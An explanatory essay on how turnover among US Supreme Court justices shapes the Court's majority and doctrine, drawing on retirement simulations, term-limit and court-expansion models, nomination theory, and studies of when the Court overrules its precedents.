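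Ayres and Kandula (2022), in *How Long is a Republican-Nominated Majority on the Supreme Court Likely to Persist?*, simulated an extreme form of this behaviour. No justice retires before serving 18 years or reaching 78, whichever comes first. After that, each justice retires as soon as their appointing party holds the presidency, and never otherwise. Justices can also die, at rates taken from actuarial tables, and every new justice is 50 when appointed. The simulation was run 10,000 times, with each run covering the next 50 years.

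Even if Democrats had a 70% chance of winning each presidential election, the Republican-appointed majority would more likely than not last over 25 years. If each party had an even chance, the majority would have a 65% chance of lasting more than 50 years. It can last this long because justices can delay retirement until a president they favor is in office, and even a party that loses most elections wins some.

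The size of the starting majority strongly affected how long it lasted. Ayres and Kandula reran the simulation as if Ginsburg had retired in 2013 and Obama had replaced her with a 50-year-old, leaving the Court at 5–4. With Democrats favoured at 70%, the Republican majority lasted about 10 years instead of more than 25.

Ayres and Kandula warned that real justices are less calculating than those in the simulation, and the past two years have supported them. Thomas, Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts had all served more than 18 years when Trump returned to office in January 2025 with a Republican Senate. Under the simulation's rule, all three would have retired at once, but none did. Justices do time their retirements, but estimates that assume they always do so probably overstate how long majorities last.

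ABC News' *Justice Samuel Alito confirms he's staying on the Supreme Court* (2026) reported in August that Alito would serve another term. In an interview published in October, before the midterm elections, he said he intended to stay through that term, which ends in mid-2027. In Roll Call's *Replacing Alito on the court?* (2026), the Republican lawyer Michael Fragoso said that a justice who took the politics seriously would have left while the Senate was so favourable. After the elections Alito told friends the result had not changed his plans, according to news reports collected in Reason's *Don't Expect a Lame-Duck Supreme Court Vacancy* (2026). Thomas has said in the past that he means to serve at least 43 years, which would take him into the 2030s. Stanton notes that he would become the longest-serving justice in history in May 2028.

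### The Senate elected in 2026

Justices Thomas and Alito will soon have less chance of a like-minded successor. Democrats gained nine Senate seats in the midterms, their most since 1958, and will hold the chamber by 56 to 44 from January 2027, according to Associated Press' *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). Republicans could still confirm a nominee in the few weeks before then. Experts cited by Jouvenal (2026), in *GOP's losses will raise pressure on conservative Supreme Court justices to retire*, thought it could be 2033 before Republicans had a realistic chance of winning back enough seats to confirm a conservative. Thomas and Alito would then be well into their eighties.

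Phil Brest, who leads a progressive legal group and once advised the White House on judicial nominations, told Roll Call that Democrats could hold Alito's seat open until after the 2028 presidential election if he left in mid-2027. Fragoso, who had worked for the Republican leader who blocked Garland, doubted that it would be easy, because keeping a seat open for several months in 2016 had been hard and this would take a year and a half. If Democrats succeeded and a Democratic president filled the seat in 2029, the conservative majority would shrink to 5–4, but the median justice would still be a conservative.

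If both parties routinely used such blockades, a coalition would need the presidency and the Senate at the same time to gain a seat. That would slow replacement. It would also make retirement harder to time, because a justice would have to wait for a friendly Senate as well as a friendly president, and might die while waiting.

### Projections to 2100

Cameron and Kastellec combined most of these factors in a simulation that runs from the Court of 2024–2025 to 2100. Each year, every justice has a probability of dying or retiring that depends on age, and retirement is more likely when the president belongs to the justice's own party. The odds of each party winning the presidency are based on past elections. Each new justice votes broadly as the appointing party would want, with some variation. Cameron and Kastellec ran the simulation a thousand times and recorded the median justice in each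 run.

They found effectively no chance of a liberal median in the 2020s. The simple model above leads to the same conclusion. No Democrat can take office before January 2029, and even a Democratic president with a friendly Senate would have only about a 2% chance of replacing two of the six conservatives within a year.

From the 2030s the results split into two clusters, one moderately conservative and one moderately liberal, with little between them. The conservative cluster is much larger in the 2030s and 2040s, and the results still lean conservative in the 2080s. Cameron and Kastellec trace most of this lean to 2016, when the Garland blockade and Trump's victory gave Republicans the seat that led to a 6–3 majority. Timed retirements and long tenures then help preserve that majority. The simulated blocs gradually become more equal, and control of the Court may then alternate between them.

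One assumption behind this long projection has already failed. In the original 2021 version, Democrats kept the White House in 2024 in about 70% of simulations. Cameron and Kastellec had to rerun the simulation after Trump won, because his victory ruled out Democratic appointments until at least 2029. They note that the projection could also go wrong if one party dominates the presidency for a long period. Presidents might go back to choosing justices casually, as they often did in the mid-twentieth century, which would weaken the partisan sort (the close match between a president's party and how the justice votes). Sitting justices might moderate their rulings to protect the Court's standing. Unpopular rulings might also affect elections, which the simulation treats as independent of what the Court does.

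The 2080s result means only that conservative medians remain somewhat more common than liberal ones across the thousand runs. It is not a prediction that conservatives will hold the Court until then.

### Fixed terms

The usual reform proposal, which Calabresi and Lindgren also make, is staggered 18-year terms. It would give every president two appointments per four-year presidential term. The simulator includes this plan and one with nine-year terms, which gives a president about four.

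Fixed terms, unlike life tenure, limit how long a coalition that fills every vacancy must wait for a majority. It needs at most five appointments, whichever justices leave first, and those take no more than ten years under 18-year terms or five under nine-year terms. With fixed terms, the Court would also reflect more recent elections. The nine current justices joined an average of about 15 years ago, while the average would settle at nine years under 18-year terms and four and a half under nine-year terms.

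Suppose, again as an illustration, that the White House changes parties every eight years and that justices always vote with the party that appointed them. Under 18-year terms, each party appoints four justices in its eight years. The eight newest justices split four to four, and the longest-serving justice comes from the same party as the newest. The Court is therefore always divided 5–4, and the majority flips with the first appointment after the White House changes parties.

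With nine-year terms, each party appoints eight justices in its eight years, so a new president inherits a court on which the other party appointed eight of the nine justices. The majority changes only with the new party's fifth appointment, about five years later. The shorter term therefore produces lopsided courts that are out of step with the president about half the time. Real elections are much less regular, but the example shows that halving the term does not necessarily halve the lag.

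The published simulations of 18-year terms mostly fit this picture. In *The Future of the Supreme Court*, Kastellec and Cameron found that staggered terms would prevent any long-run ideological bias in the Court's membership. They expected confirmation fights to become more frequent but less intense, since every president would get the same number of seats. In *Designing Supreme Court Term Limits*, Chilton, Epps and colleagues compared the main proposals with the Court's real history. They found that the Court had been extremely unbalanced for 60% of the time since 1937, and that any of the major proposals would have cut that time by almost half, according to WashU's *Supreme Court term limits would greatly reduce imbalance on the court*.

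Terms of 18 years might also make doctrine less stable. Vanderbilt University's *Supreme Court term limits could lead to constitutional whiplash* (2019) reports another research team's finding that, with such terms in force, the Court could have overturned and reinstated *Roe v. Wade* up to three times in four decades. That is an upper limit, and justices don't always overturn a precedent as soon as they have the votes. But they would have many opportunities on a Court that is usually divided 5–4 and gets a new member every two years, particularly now that presidents have become better at picking reliable allies. Slow and irregular turnover biases the Court towards whoever happened to get more vacancies to fill, though it also protects doctrine from being reversed every few years.

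The speed of any reform would depend heavily on how it treated sitting justices. Calabresi and Lindgren would exempt all of them, along with anyone nominated by the president in office when their amendment was ratified, so the old system would fade out over decades. A constitutional amendment proposed by the Democratic congressman Johnny Olszewski would retire everyone who has served more than 18 years. That would remove Roberts, Alito and Thomas together, as Yemi points out in *Three Supreme Court Justices could be forced out at once under plan*. If Democrats then filled the three seats, a 6–3 conservative court would become a 6–3 liberal one in a single step. An amendment needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so 56 Democratic senators are far from enough to pass one.

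### Adding seats

Congress can also change the size of the Court by ordinary law, and a party that did so would not need to wait for vacancies. Four new liberal justices would turn the current 6–3 conservative court into a 7–6 liberal one. The risk is that the other party would do the same when it returned to power. *The Endgame of Court-Packing* (Chilton, Epps and colleagues, 2023) simulated a century of this contest.

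An earlier version of the paper began with four extra seats and let each later president who packed the Court add just enough to give their own party a majority. The typical result was 23 justices within 50 years and 39 within 100. In the 2023 version, the number of seats also roughly quadruples in a century, but it grows only modestly over the period that the politicians who started the process would probably care about. The 2023 version also finds that a party with a minority on the Court would control it for a meaningfully larger share of years if it started the cycle, especially in the early years.

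Balls & Strikes, a legal commentary site that favours expansion, reports more detailed results from the 2023 version. If Democrats expanded the Court first, they would control it for 55 of the next 100 years. Without any expansion, they would not regain a majority of appointees until 2065. If Ginsburg had retired before 2015, or the Senate had confirmed Garland, that date would have been 2029. Chilton and colleagues made these estimates before Trump's 2024 victory, and a single date does not reflect the wide range of results that Cameron and Kastellec found, with some runs producing a liberal median as early as the 2030s. Still, the 36-year difference indicates how much can depend on one seat.

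## What a new judge brings: the coalition's choice and a later generation's views

In 2020 Amy Coney Barrett, a conservative born in 1972, succeeded Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal born in 1933. Two common beliefs about judicial turnover conflict in this case. One is that new justices hold the views of the coalition that chose them, an assumption behind the estimates of waiting times. The other is that new justices keep a court in touch with society because they grew up later. Younger Americans are more likely than older ones to support legal abortion, yet Barrett voted in 2022 to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, which Ginsburg had defended.

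New justices will reliably share the views of the coalition that appoints them only if politicians care what justices do and can predict it. They could bring a later generation's views even if presidents chose fifty-year-old lawyers at random.

### Bargaining over the median

The best-known theory of how presidents and senators bargain over a nominee focuses on the median justice. In *The Politics of Supreme Court Nominations*, Moraski and Shipan (1999) reasoned that senators should judge a nominee by where the Court's median would end up, and that the president should then pick the most congenial person the Senate would accept.

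Suppose positions run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The median justice is at 0, and the nearest neighbours are at −0.4 and 0.4. A liberal justice has left, and the president is a conservative at 0.6. The median senator decides the vote, and will accept a nominee as long as the new median justice is no further from the senator than the old one. If the senator is at s and the old median justice was at j, the acceptable medians lie between j and 2s − j, the point equally far away on the senator's other side.

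| Middle senator's position | New medians the Senate accepts | President's best nominee | New median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | −0.4 to 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the median stops at 0.4 because the justice already at that point becomes the fifth in line. In the last row, any move of the median to the right would make the senator worse off, so the president gains nothing from the vacancy. If a conservative had left instead, appointing another conservative would have kept the median at 0, and even a liberal Senate should have confirmed the nominee.

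Moraski and Shipan found that presidents' choices supported their predictions. Cameron and Kastellec (2016), in *Are Supreme Court Nominations a Move-the-Median Game?*, tested the theory on all 46 nominations from 1937 to 2010, placing presidents, senators, justices and nominees on a common scale, and found very little support for it. They also tried versions in which senators care about the nominee's own views as well as the median. The most accurate version correctly predicted about 68% of senators' votes. When it predicted a vote against the nominee, senators voted in favour three times as often as against.

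Presidents took advantage of this leniency. On one of two measures of ideology, 20 of the 46 nominees would have moved the Court's median further from the middle senator, and the Senate confirmed 16 of those 20. The measures are imprecise, and only 11 of the 20 cases are statistically clear. Still, a new justice in this period usually brought the president's preferences to the Court, with less compromise than the theory predicts.

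There is little evidence of how this bargain works today. Kastellec (2024) notes in *Is the U.S. Supreme Court Facing a Crisis of Democratic Legitimacy?* that no vacancy arose under divided government between 1991 and 2016, when the Senate ignored Merrick Garland's nomination. The president's party controlled the Senate for all four later nominees.

### How appointees came to match their party

Justices have life tenure, so a president can't discipline them later and the choice of person is decisive. Cameron and Kastellec reason that a president who wants a reliable liberal must find someone who is already liberal and will probably stay so for decades. A president who cares less about ideology can use the seat to return a political favor or please a faction, and may end up with a justice of almost any outlook. Cameron and Kastellec compared justices' voting scores with the appointing president's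 party and found both patterns at different times.

| Period | Match between party and votes | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1930s | Fairly close | Benjamin Cardozo and Harlan Stone, liberal or moderately liberal Republican appointees; James McReynolds, a very conservative Democratic one |
| 1940s | Poor | A large group of moderately conservative Democratic appointees |
| 1950s | Poor | The same group, plus Earl Warren and William Brennan, liberal Republican appointees |
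| 1960s to 1990s | Closer, roughly as in the 1930s | At various times Warren, Brennan, Harry Blackmun, John Paul Stevens and David Souter, all Republican appointees |
| 2000s | Close | Stevens and Souter |
| 2010s onwards | Complete | None |

Once the Court had accepted the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman felt free to use vacancies for patronage, and Dwight Eisenhower did much the same. Cameron and Kastellec's earlier study found that, at least by one measure, these three presidents nominated all eight of the nominees who were on the wrong side of the Court's old median from the president's point of view.

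The later match may have arisen because presidents chose more carefully, or because the parties sorted themselves, so that almost any prominent Democratic lawyer is now a liberal. Conservative Southern Democrats, who made up much of the pool Roosevelt and Truman chose from, have largely disappeared. Cameron and Kastellec doubt that sorting alone explains the match, and they offer two further pieces of evidence.

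The first comes from party platforms. Before the 1960s these almost never mentioned particular Supreme Court cases or said what views a nominee should hold. Republican platforms then began to include litmus tests, or demands that nominees hold specific positions, which grew to cover law and order, abortion, same-sex marriage, guns and opposition to the Affordable Care Act. Democratic platforms followed in the 1980s with fewer policy demands, mainly on abortion and campaign finance, and more about the race and sex of nominees. A platform doesn't bind a president, but these demands suggest whose preferences an appointment reflects. They came from organised groups inside each party, whose members care far more about courts than most voters do.

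The second is a change in nominees' careers. Earlier presidents often chose politicians and senior administrators, such as the senator Hugo Black and the treasury secretary Fred Vinson. Recent nominees more often combine a degree from a top law school with experience as a federal judge, an executive-branch lawyer and a law professor. This combination has become much more common among nominees but not among the other people on presidents' shortlists. Presidents were therefore choosing people with this background from a broader field, which party sorting alone does not easily explain.

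Presidents now have better information about nominees' views because they can read years of signed judicial opinions, which are closer to a justice's work than a senator's record is. Dahl thought that nominees' views were easy to know because most had taken sides in public life, but a senator's record reflects his voters and party leaders as well as his own views.

### Partisan entrenchment

The law professors Jack Balkin and Sanford Levinson treat this as a normal way for a constitution to change. They set out their theory, called partisan entrenchment, in *Understanding the Constitutional Revolution* (2001), soon after the Court settled the 2000 presidential election in *Bush v. Gore*. A party that wins the presidency appoints judges who share its view of the Constitution. The judges stay after the president leaves, so the party keeps some power even if it later loses elections. Doctrine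 changes once the party has appointed enough of them.

Balkin and Levinson consider this broadly legitimate, because a party has to win several elections to do it. They objected to *Bush v. Gore* because it reversed the order, with five justices in effect helping to choose the president who would appoint their future colleagues.

The theory resembles Dahl's but relies less on a single coalition being in charge. A court can include judges who represent the different past coalitions that appointed them. The theory also differs from that of Bruce Ackerman, another law professor, who attributes the great constitutional changes to rare periods of popular mobilisation that voters then confirm at the polls. In Balkin's *What Teles Can Tell Us About Constitutional Change*, change comes in small steps as well as large ones and depends most on who appoints the judges.

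In *Why Liberals and Conservatives Flipped on Judicial Restraint*, Balkin says that parties have used appointments to put ideological allies on the courts since the earliest days of the republic. The record of the 1940s and 1950s doesn't fit this well, because presidents then could have entrenched their party's views but often preferred to use appointments for other purposes.

Balkin acknowledged in *Roe and Partisan Entrenchment* (2008) that abortion is an awkward case for the theory. He agreed that elections matter a great deal but said that *Roe*'s survival still needed explaining. By 1992 Republicans had held the White House for twelve years, and Republican presidents had appointed eight of the nine justices. Yet that year five of those eight formed a majority that reaffirmed the core of *Roe*. Byron White, the only Democratic appointee, was among the four who would have overturned it.

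Part of the explanation is that these appointments also served other purposes. Ronald Reagan had promised to appoint a woman when he chose Sandra Day O'Connor, and he turned to Anthony Kennedy only after a Democratic Senate had rejected Robert Bork. This explanation preserves the theory of partisan entrenchment but narrows it. The theory predicts doctrine well when a party agrees on what it wants, screens nominees for it and controls the Senate, and much less well otherwise.

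Other critics accepted the description but disliked what followed from it. According to Balkin's *Constitutionalism* (2008), the journalist Dahlia Lithwick objected to the normative implications, while the law professor Eric Posner thought the account made judicial review superfluous. If judges only repeat what the winning party thinks, a legislature could do the job without them. But judges who outlast their party don't repeat what the current winners think, and a national coalition can use a court against states that it cannot practically control through Congress. Posner's objection is strongest for a court whose judges turn over very quickly.

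Tamanaha (2008), in *If Partisan Entrenchment Is Correct, Why Bother Articulating a Theory of Constitutional Interpretation?*, used the theory to question Balkin's other work on how judges ought to read the Constitution. If appointments decide doctrine, it isn't clear who such advice is for. A reasonable answer is that interpretive theories influence who gets appointed. Conservative lawyers spent decades promoting originalism, the view that judges should follow the Constitution's original meaning, and Republican presidents then used it to identify allies.

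Balkin later added a larger cycle of party "regimes" to the theory, borrowed from the political scientist Stephen Skowronek. He predicted that the long period of Republican advantage begun by Reagan would soon give way to one in which Democrats win most elections. Mayer, in *The Cycles of Constitutional Time: Some Skeptical Questions*, doubts the scheme. Trump's return in 2024 and the large Democratic gains in 2026 give it little support. Frequent changes of control are also a problem for Dahl's version. Kastellec points out that Dahl wrote when the parties were unusually close together and much of the country accepted the New Deal settlement. No comparable coalition exists today, so a new justice brings the views of whichever party held office when the seat opened.

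### What gets lost between voters and nominees

The party that makes the appointments may not even have won the popular vote. Republican presidents have made 16 of the 21 appointments since the 1968 election, counting William Rehnquist's promotion to chief justice, although their party won the popular vote in only six of the fourteen elections from 1968 to 2020. Had appointments been proportional to popular-vote wins, Republicans would have made nine.

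The Electoral College explains less of this difference than one might expect. It chooses presidents state by state, and it gave Republicans two presidencies in this period, in 2000 and 2016, that the national vote would not have. They therefore won eight of the fourteen elections. If every presidential term had brought the same number of vacancies, they would have made twelve appointments. Of the seven extra appointments, then, the Electoral College accounts for about three and the uneven timing of vacancies for about four. (George W. Bush also made his two appointments after winning the popular vote in 2004, though he might not have been president then without the 2000 result.)

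The Senate's tilt towards small states adds another distortion. In *The Supreme Court's Legitimacy Problem*, McMahon describes a "numerical minority" justice as one confirmed by senators who represent fewer voters than the senators opposed, counting the votes each senator won at their last election. The 50 senators who supported Brett Kavanaugh in 2018 had won 24.5 million fewer votes than the 48 who opposed him. By this count there have been five such justices in American history, and all are on the Court now: Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito, Neil Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett.

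McMahon's totals show that the Senate's approval of a judge is weak evidence of the public's. They don't show that most Americans opposed Kavanaugh, because they come from elections held in different years, with very different turnout, and people who vote for a senator may disagree with that senator about a judge. The Senate's approval was sometimes better evidence in the early years of direct Senate elections. Henry Cabot Lodge, a Republican from Massachusetts, detested Louis Brandeis's politics but did not try to block his nomination in 1916, apparently because Lodge was about to face voters who might have punished him for it. McMahon points out that Kavanaugh's supporters in the Senate had little to fear from voters, because party loyalty now decides most Senate races.

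Voters also send only a weak signal about judicial appointments. Kastellec reports that nominations still rank fairly low among the public's priorities in surveys, even after the fights of the past decade.

Finally, presidents choose from a small and unusual group. Of the nine current justices, all but Elena Kagan came straight from a federal appeals court, and all but Barrett attended law school at Harvard or Yale. Bonica and Sen (2020), in *The Judicial Tug of War*, found that American lawyers lean to the left of the public. A conservative president therefore has to search harder than a liberal one, which may be one reason Republicans developed screening first.

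The group continues to matter after the appointment. In *Why the Supreme Court Cares About Elites, Not the American People*, Baum and Devins (2010) argue that justices want the respect of the people they know and read, such as other judges, legal academics and journalists. Few justices have much reason to seek the average voter's approval. Much of the evidence is biographical and hard to test, but the argument fits people who have spent their careers among lawyers. If Baum and Devins are right, a new justice represents a party as its legal elite understands it.

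### A later generation on the bench

Cohort replacement changes a group's average views without anyone changing their mind, because older members leave and younger ones with different views arrive. It can only matter much if people keep the views they formed when young.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested this on 183 attitudes and behaviours in the General Social Survey, a large American survey that interviewed the same people three times, two years apart. If people update their views, their second answer should predict the third much better than the first does. If their answers only vary around a settled view, the first and second should predict the third about equally well. The results were mixed but closer to the settled-view pattern. Lasting change was somewhat more common among the young and on prominent public issues.

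Constitutional disputes are often prominent public issues, so they may be an exception. Baunach (2012), in *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010*, found that support for same-sex marriage rose mostly because people changed their minds, and secondarily because of generational turnover. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used surveys from several countries that had followed people for longer, and found that people can change lastingly in adulthood, though early life also leaves a strong imprint. Generational turnover seems to explain much of the slow movement in social attitudes, but not the fastest changes.

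Courts go through this turnover too, but their members are older than most adults. The nine current justices are about 66 on average, while the typical American adult is in their late forties. The justices' average birth year is 1960, so they came of age around 1980.

When presidents appoint younger justices, a coalition waits longer for seats to open, but the Court's members come from a later generation. Suppose that every justice leaves at 76. If presidents appoint people aged 60, each serves 16 years and the Court's average age is about 68. If they appoint people aged 50, each serves 26 years and the average age falls to 63, so the justices were born, on average, five years later. Brandeis was nearly 60 when he joined the Court, and McMahon thinks his age alone would make him an unlikely choice today.

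There is very little research on whether a later birth date changes how a justice votes. Researchers have studied the party, race and sex of American judges extensively, but when they compare "cohorts", they usually mean the judges appointed by one president, which mixes generation with party. A judge's age is also the current year minus the year of birth, so with only nine justices, researchers can't easily separate the effects of generation, aging and changing times on how a justice votes.

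The few obvious comparisons suggest that party matters far more than generation. Ketanji Brown Jackson and Barrett were born sixteen months apart and usually take opposite sides when the Court splits ideologically. In 2015 the Court recognised a constitutional right to same-sex marriage by five votes to four, at a time when young adults supported it much more than older ones. The justices in the majority had an average birth year of 1944, compared with 1947 for the dissenters, and included three of the four oldest justices, the opposite of what we would expect if generation had decided the case.

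A judge's generation might matter more on questions that neither party screens nominees for. No president today needs to ask a nominee about laws against interracial marriage, because lawyers of nominees' age in both parties grew up believing such laws were wrong. But they also grew up with precedents against those laws, and nobody seems to have separated the two influences.

Training can change how judges decide, though the best evidence comes from a course for sitting judges. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, studied a two-week economics programme that almost half of federal judges attended in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Afterwards, participants used more economic language, ruled more conservatively in economic cases and sided less often with regulators. If two weeks can do this, three years of law school may well influence how each generation of judges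 decides, but this study can't show how large that effect is.

### Drift after appointment

Both beliefs also depend on new justices keeping roughly the views they arrived with. Epstein, Martin, Quinn and Segal (2007), in *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, found that nearly every justice since the 1930s had moved left or right, and that some had changed direction more than once. A president could be fairly confident of an appointee's views in the first term but less so in later ones.

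They measured drift with scores based on which justices vote together in each term. The cases change from year to year, so a justice's score can change even if the justice's views do not. If a more conservative Court begins to hear challenges to settled liberal precedents, a moderate who votes to keep those precedents will look more liberal than before. Stevens, who joined the Court as a moderate Republican and left as the leader of its liberal wing, said that the Court had changed more than he had.

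Some justices' views clearly drift after they are appointed. Nixon appointed Blackmun in 1970 as a law-and-order conservative, and two years later Blackmun voted to keep the death penalty, although he said he abhorred it. In 1994 he announced that he would no longer vote to uphold any death sentence.

Drift of this kind weakens the link between a coalition and its justices. If justices drift in the same direction as public opinion, it could also bring the Court closer to the public without any vacancy, which would be a form of direct response. But Baum and Devins explain the drift of Republican appointees such as Blackmun differently. In their account, Washington's legal and media elite leaned liberal, so a justice who wanted its respect had reason to move left. In *The Company They Keep* (2019), they argue that conservatives now have their own legal elite, centred on the Federalist Society,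 a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. A conservative justice can win respect from that elite without moving left.

Presidents have also learned whom to avoid appointing. *Does Federal Executive Branch Experience Explain Why Some Republican Supreme Court Justices "Evolve" and Others Don't?* (Dorf, 2007) covers the twelve justices whom Republican presidents had appointed since Nixon took office. Those who had worked in the federal executive branch stayed conservative, while those without that experience turned out to be moderate or liberal. Such work may strengthen a lawyer's convictions, or it may simply let future presidents see those convictions up close.

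Twelve people are too few to tell, and Trump's three later appointees do not settle the question. Gorsuch and Kavanaugh had worked in the executive branch and Barrett had not, but her newspaper-based score, described earlier, is close to those of the other Republican appointees.

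## How new judges turn into new doctrine

Even a new justice who votes reliably cannot change the law alone. Someone has to bring a suitable case, four justices have to agree to hear it, five have to sign an opinion that changes the rule, and lower courts have to apply it. Respect for precedent, or stare decisis, can slow each of these steps.

Precedent sometimes hardly slows new justices. In February 1870 the Court held that Congress could not force creditors to accept paper money for debts that predated the legal tender law. President Ulysses Grant then filled two seats, and fifteen months later both new justices joined the three earlier dissenters to overrule the decision, five to four. Segall (2026), in *Precedent and Personnel*, treats these cases as early evidence that, without real respect for precedent, justices can change the law whenever a majority wants to. Justices do have that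 power but have seldom used it so quickly.

### Choosing cases and shrinking old ones

The Court receives about 5,000 petitions a year and hears fewer than 100 cases. Four votes are enough to accept a case, so a new justice can change which cases the Court decides before voting on any outcome, as Kiel (2025) points out in *Good for This Day and This Day Only*. The justices can also turn cases away until the politics of an issue are more favorable, according to Dodson (2025) in *The Supreme Court and Public Opinion*. Precedent slows change at this stage because the Court usually steps in where lower courts disagree, and lower courts that follow precedent mostly reach the same answer.

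Once the justices take a case, the majority has to agree on reasons as well as a winner, because the reasons bind later courts. The author of an opinion needs four colleagues to join it. Cameron and Kastellec argue that an author from a bloc of five or more can get their votes without conceding much, while an author from a smaller bloc has to soften the opinion to attract a moderate. Five conservative justices are already enough to win, but a sixth lets the bloc lose its most cautious member and still write the opinion the others want.

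Instead of overruling a precedent it dislikes, a majority can distinguish it, by finding that the new case differs in some important way, or keep the old test while changing what it requires. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) the Court changed its 1986 framework for judging whether voting districts dilute minority votes. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the majority was only updating the framework, and Justice Elena Kagan replied that the majority had transformed it, according to Wake Up To Politics' *How Often Does the Supreme Court Overturn Precedent?* (2026). Counts of overruled precedents leave out changes like this.

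Narrowing a precedent can also make it easier to overrule later. A 1935 decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president. In 2020 the Court refused to extend that protection to an agency with a single director. In 2025, as the CNN reporter John Fritze describes, it let President Trump's firing of two senior labor officials stand. In 2026 it overruled the 1935 decision.

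A new justice can change results fastest on emergency requests, which the Court decides without full argument. In May 2020 the justices refused, five to four, to lift California's pandemic limits on church services, with Ruth Bader Ginsburg in the majority. In November, a month after Amy Coney Barrett took Ginsburg's seat, they blocked New York's limits, also five to four. By the following April the new majority had announced a general rule that a restriction on worship faces the strictest review if the government treats any comparable secular activity better. Although Kiel warns that the comparison is imperfect because people also knew more about the virus by then, no sitting justice had to change sides for the result to flip.

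### When the Court overrules itself

According to the Congressional Research Service, the justices say they need a "special justification" to overrule a constitutional precedent, or at least strong grounds beyond thinking the earlier decision wrong. They consider how badly the earlier Court reasoned, whether judges can apply its rule in practice and how many people have relied on it. These questions leave plenty of room for disagreement, but the Court rarely overrules itself. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* puts the total at 236 of 29,202 rulings up to the term that began in 2024.

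The best evidence on what makes the Court more likely to overrule a precedent comes from Spriggs and Hansford's *Explaining the Overruling of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (2002). They followed 5,971 precedents set between 1946 and 1995, of which the Court overruled 97 in that period. For each year, they measured the ideological distance between the current median justice and the middle of the majority that set the precedent, based on how often each justice voted for the liberal side in that area of law. Each extra percentage point of distance raised the yearly risk of overruling by 4.4%, so ten points raised it by about half.

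That is half of a very small number, since an average precedent had a 97% chance of lasting fifty years. A constitutional precedent decided by a single vote still had a 78% chance if the Court moved steadily away from it, to the greatest distance in the data. The chance fell to about 20% if the Court did not move at all but distinguished, limited or criticised the precedent once every five years.

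Spriggs and Hansford conclude that legal norms affect overruling more than ideology does. This probably understates the effect of turnover, because new justices may be the ones who narrow an old precedent. If so, some of the effect that Spriggs and Hansford attribute to narrowing comes from appointments. The study also found no sign that the views of Congress and the president affected the risk of overruling, which counts against the theory that justices adjust to what the elected branches will tolerate.

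By a 2005 count, the Court had overruled itself only four times without any change of membership since the original decision. This is weak evidence that new justices cause overrulings. According to Pew Research Center, overruled decisions had stood for about 29 years on average, and new justices nearly always join the Court over so long a period.

By Kiel's count, 15 of 28 changes of justice since 1953 produced a new median justice, and in 11 of those the old and new medians were ideologically close. Even replacing Thurgood Marshall, a liberal, with Clarence Thomas, a conservative, seldom decided a case by itself. In Thomas's first five years, his vote was essential in 42 of 479 cases, and only three of those altered a precedent.

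Republican appointees vote to overrule precedents more often than Democratic appointees, but the evidence for this gap is weaker than it looks. Schultz and Bourgault (2025), in *John Roberts' Supreme Court*, examined 16 constitutional cases from 2005 to 2022. Republican appointees cast 74.7% of their votes to overrule, and Democratic appointees 44.4%. The sample leaves out cases where the Court considered overruling and declined, except for *Gamble v. United States*, which seems to have been included by mistake. (Removing it changes the figures only to about 74% and 42%.) Republican appointees also held a majority for nearly the whole period, so they would tend to be on the winning side of any overruling. The gap might well reverse under a liberal majority facing conservative precedents, and the Court overruled about twice as many precedents per term under Earl Warren as it has under John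 Roberts.

### Precedents that lose their authors

Appeals courts are supposed to follow a Supreme Court precedent until the Supreme Court overrules it. Benjamin and Vanberg, in *Judicial Retirements and the Staying Power of U.S. Supreme Court Decisions*, found that appeals courts follow a precedent less often as the justices who joined it leave the Court. They tracked how appeals courts treated 5,813 opinions between 1953 and 2012. Once all the justices who had joined a unanimous opinion had left, appeals courts explicitly followed it about 70% less often, and criticised, questioned or limited it about nine times as often. These estimates control for the opinion's age and the Court's ideological shifts.

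Even so, open criticism was rare, and about 83% of the opinions never drew any. But it may matter more than its frequency suggests, because Epstein, Landes and Liptak (2015) found in *The Decision to Depart (or Not) from Constitutional Precedent* that criticism from lower courts and lawyers was one of the stronger predictors of the Roberts Court's departures from precedent. Turnover can therefore weaken a precedent through criticism in the lower courts before a new majority acts on it.

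### Roosevelt's justices and a farmer's wheat

In January 1936 the Court voted six to three to strike down Franklin Roosevelt's first farm programme, which taxed food processors and paid farmers to plant less. A Gallup poll published around then found that most people opposed the programme, although Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states that November. He had not yet appointed any of the nine justices.

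In April 1937 the same nine justices upheld a federal law protecting union organising, in a case about a steel company. Charles Evans Hughes, Louis Brandeis, Harlan Stone, Benjamin Cardozo and Owen Roberts, who supplied a crucial fifth vote, outvoted Willis Van Devanter, James McReynolds, George Sutherland and Pierce Butler. New appointments can't explain that result, but later ones help explain why it lasted and how far the new doctrine went.

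| Federal power at issue | Roosevelt appointees taking part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Union organising, April 1937 | None | Upheld, 5–4 |
| Tobacco quotas, April 1939 | Hugo Black, Stanley Reed, Felix Frankfurter | Upheld; Butler and McReynolds dissented |
| Wages and hours, February 1941 | The same three, plus William Douglas and Frank Murphy | Upheld unanimously |
| Home-grown wheat, November 1942 | The same five, plus Robert Jackson | Upheld unanimously |

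All four dissenters of 1937 had left the Court by February 1941, but so had Brandeis and Cardozo, who had been in the majority. A president hostile to the New Deal could have filled those two seats with justices willing to reverse the 1937 decision. Roosevelt's appointments removed that risk, and the 1941 ruling also overturned the 1918 child labor decision.

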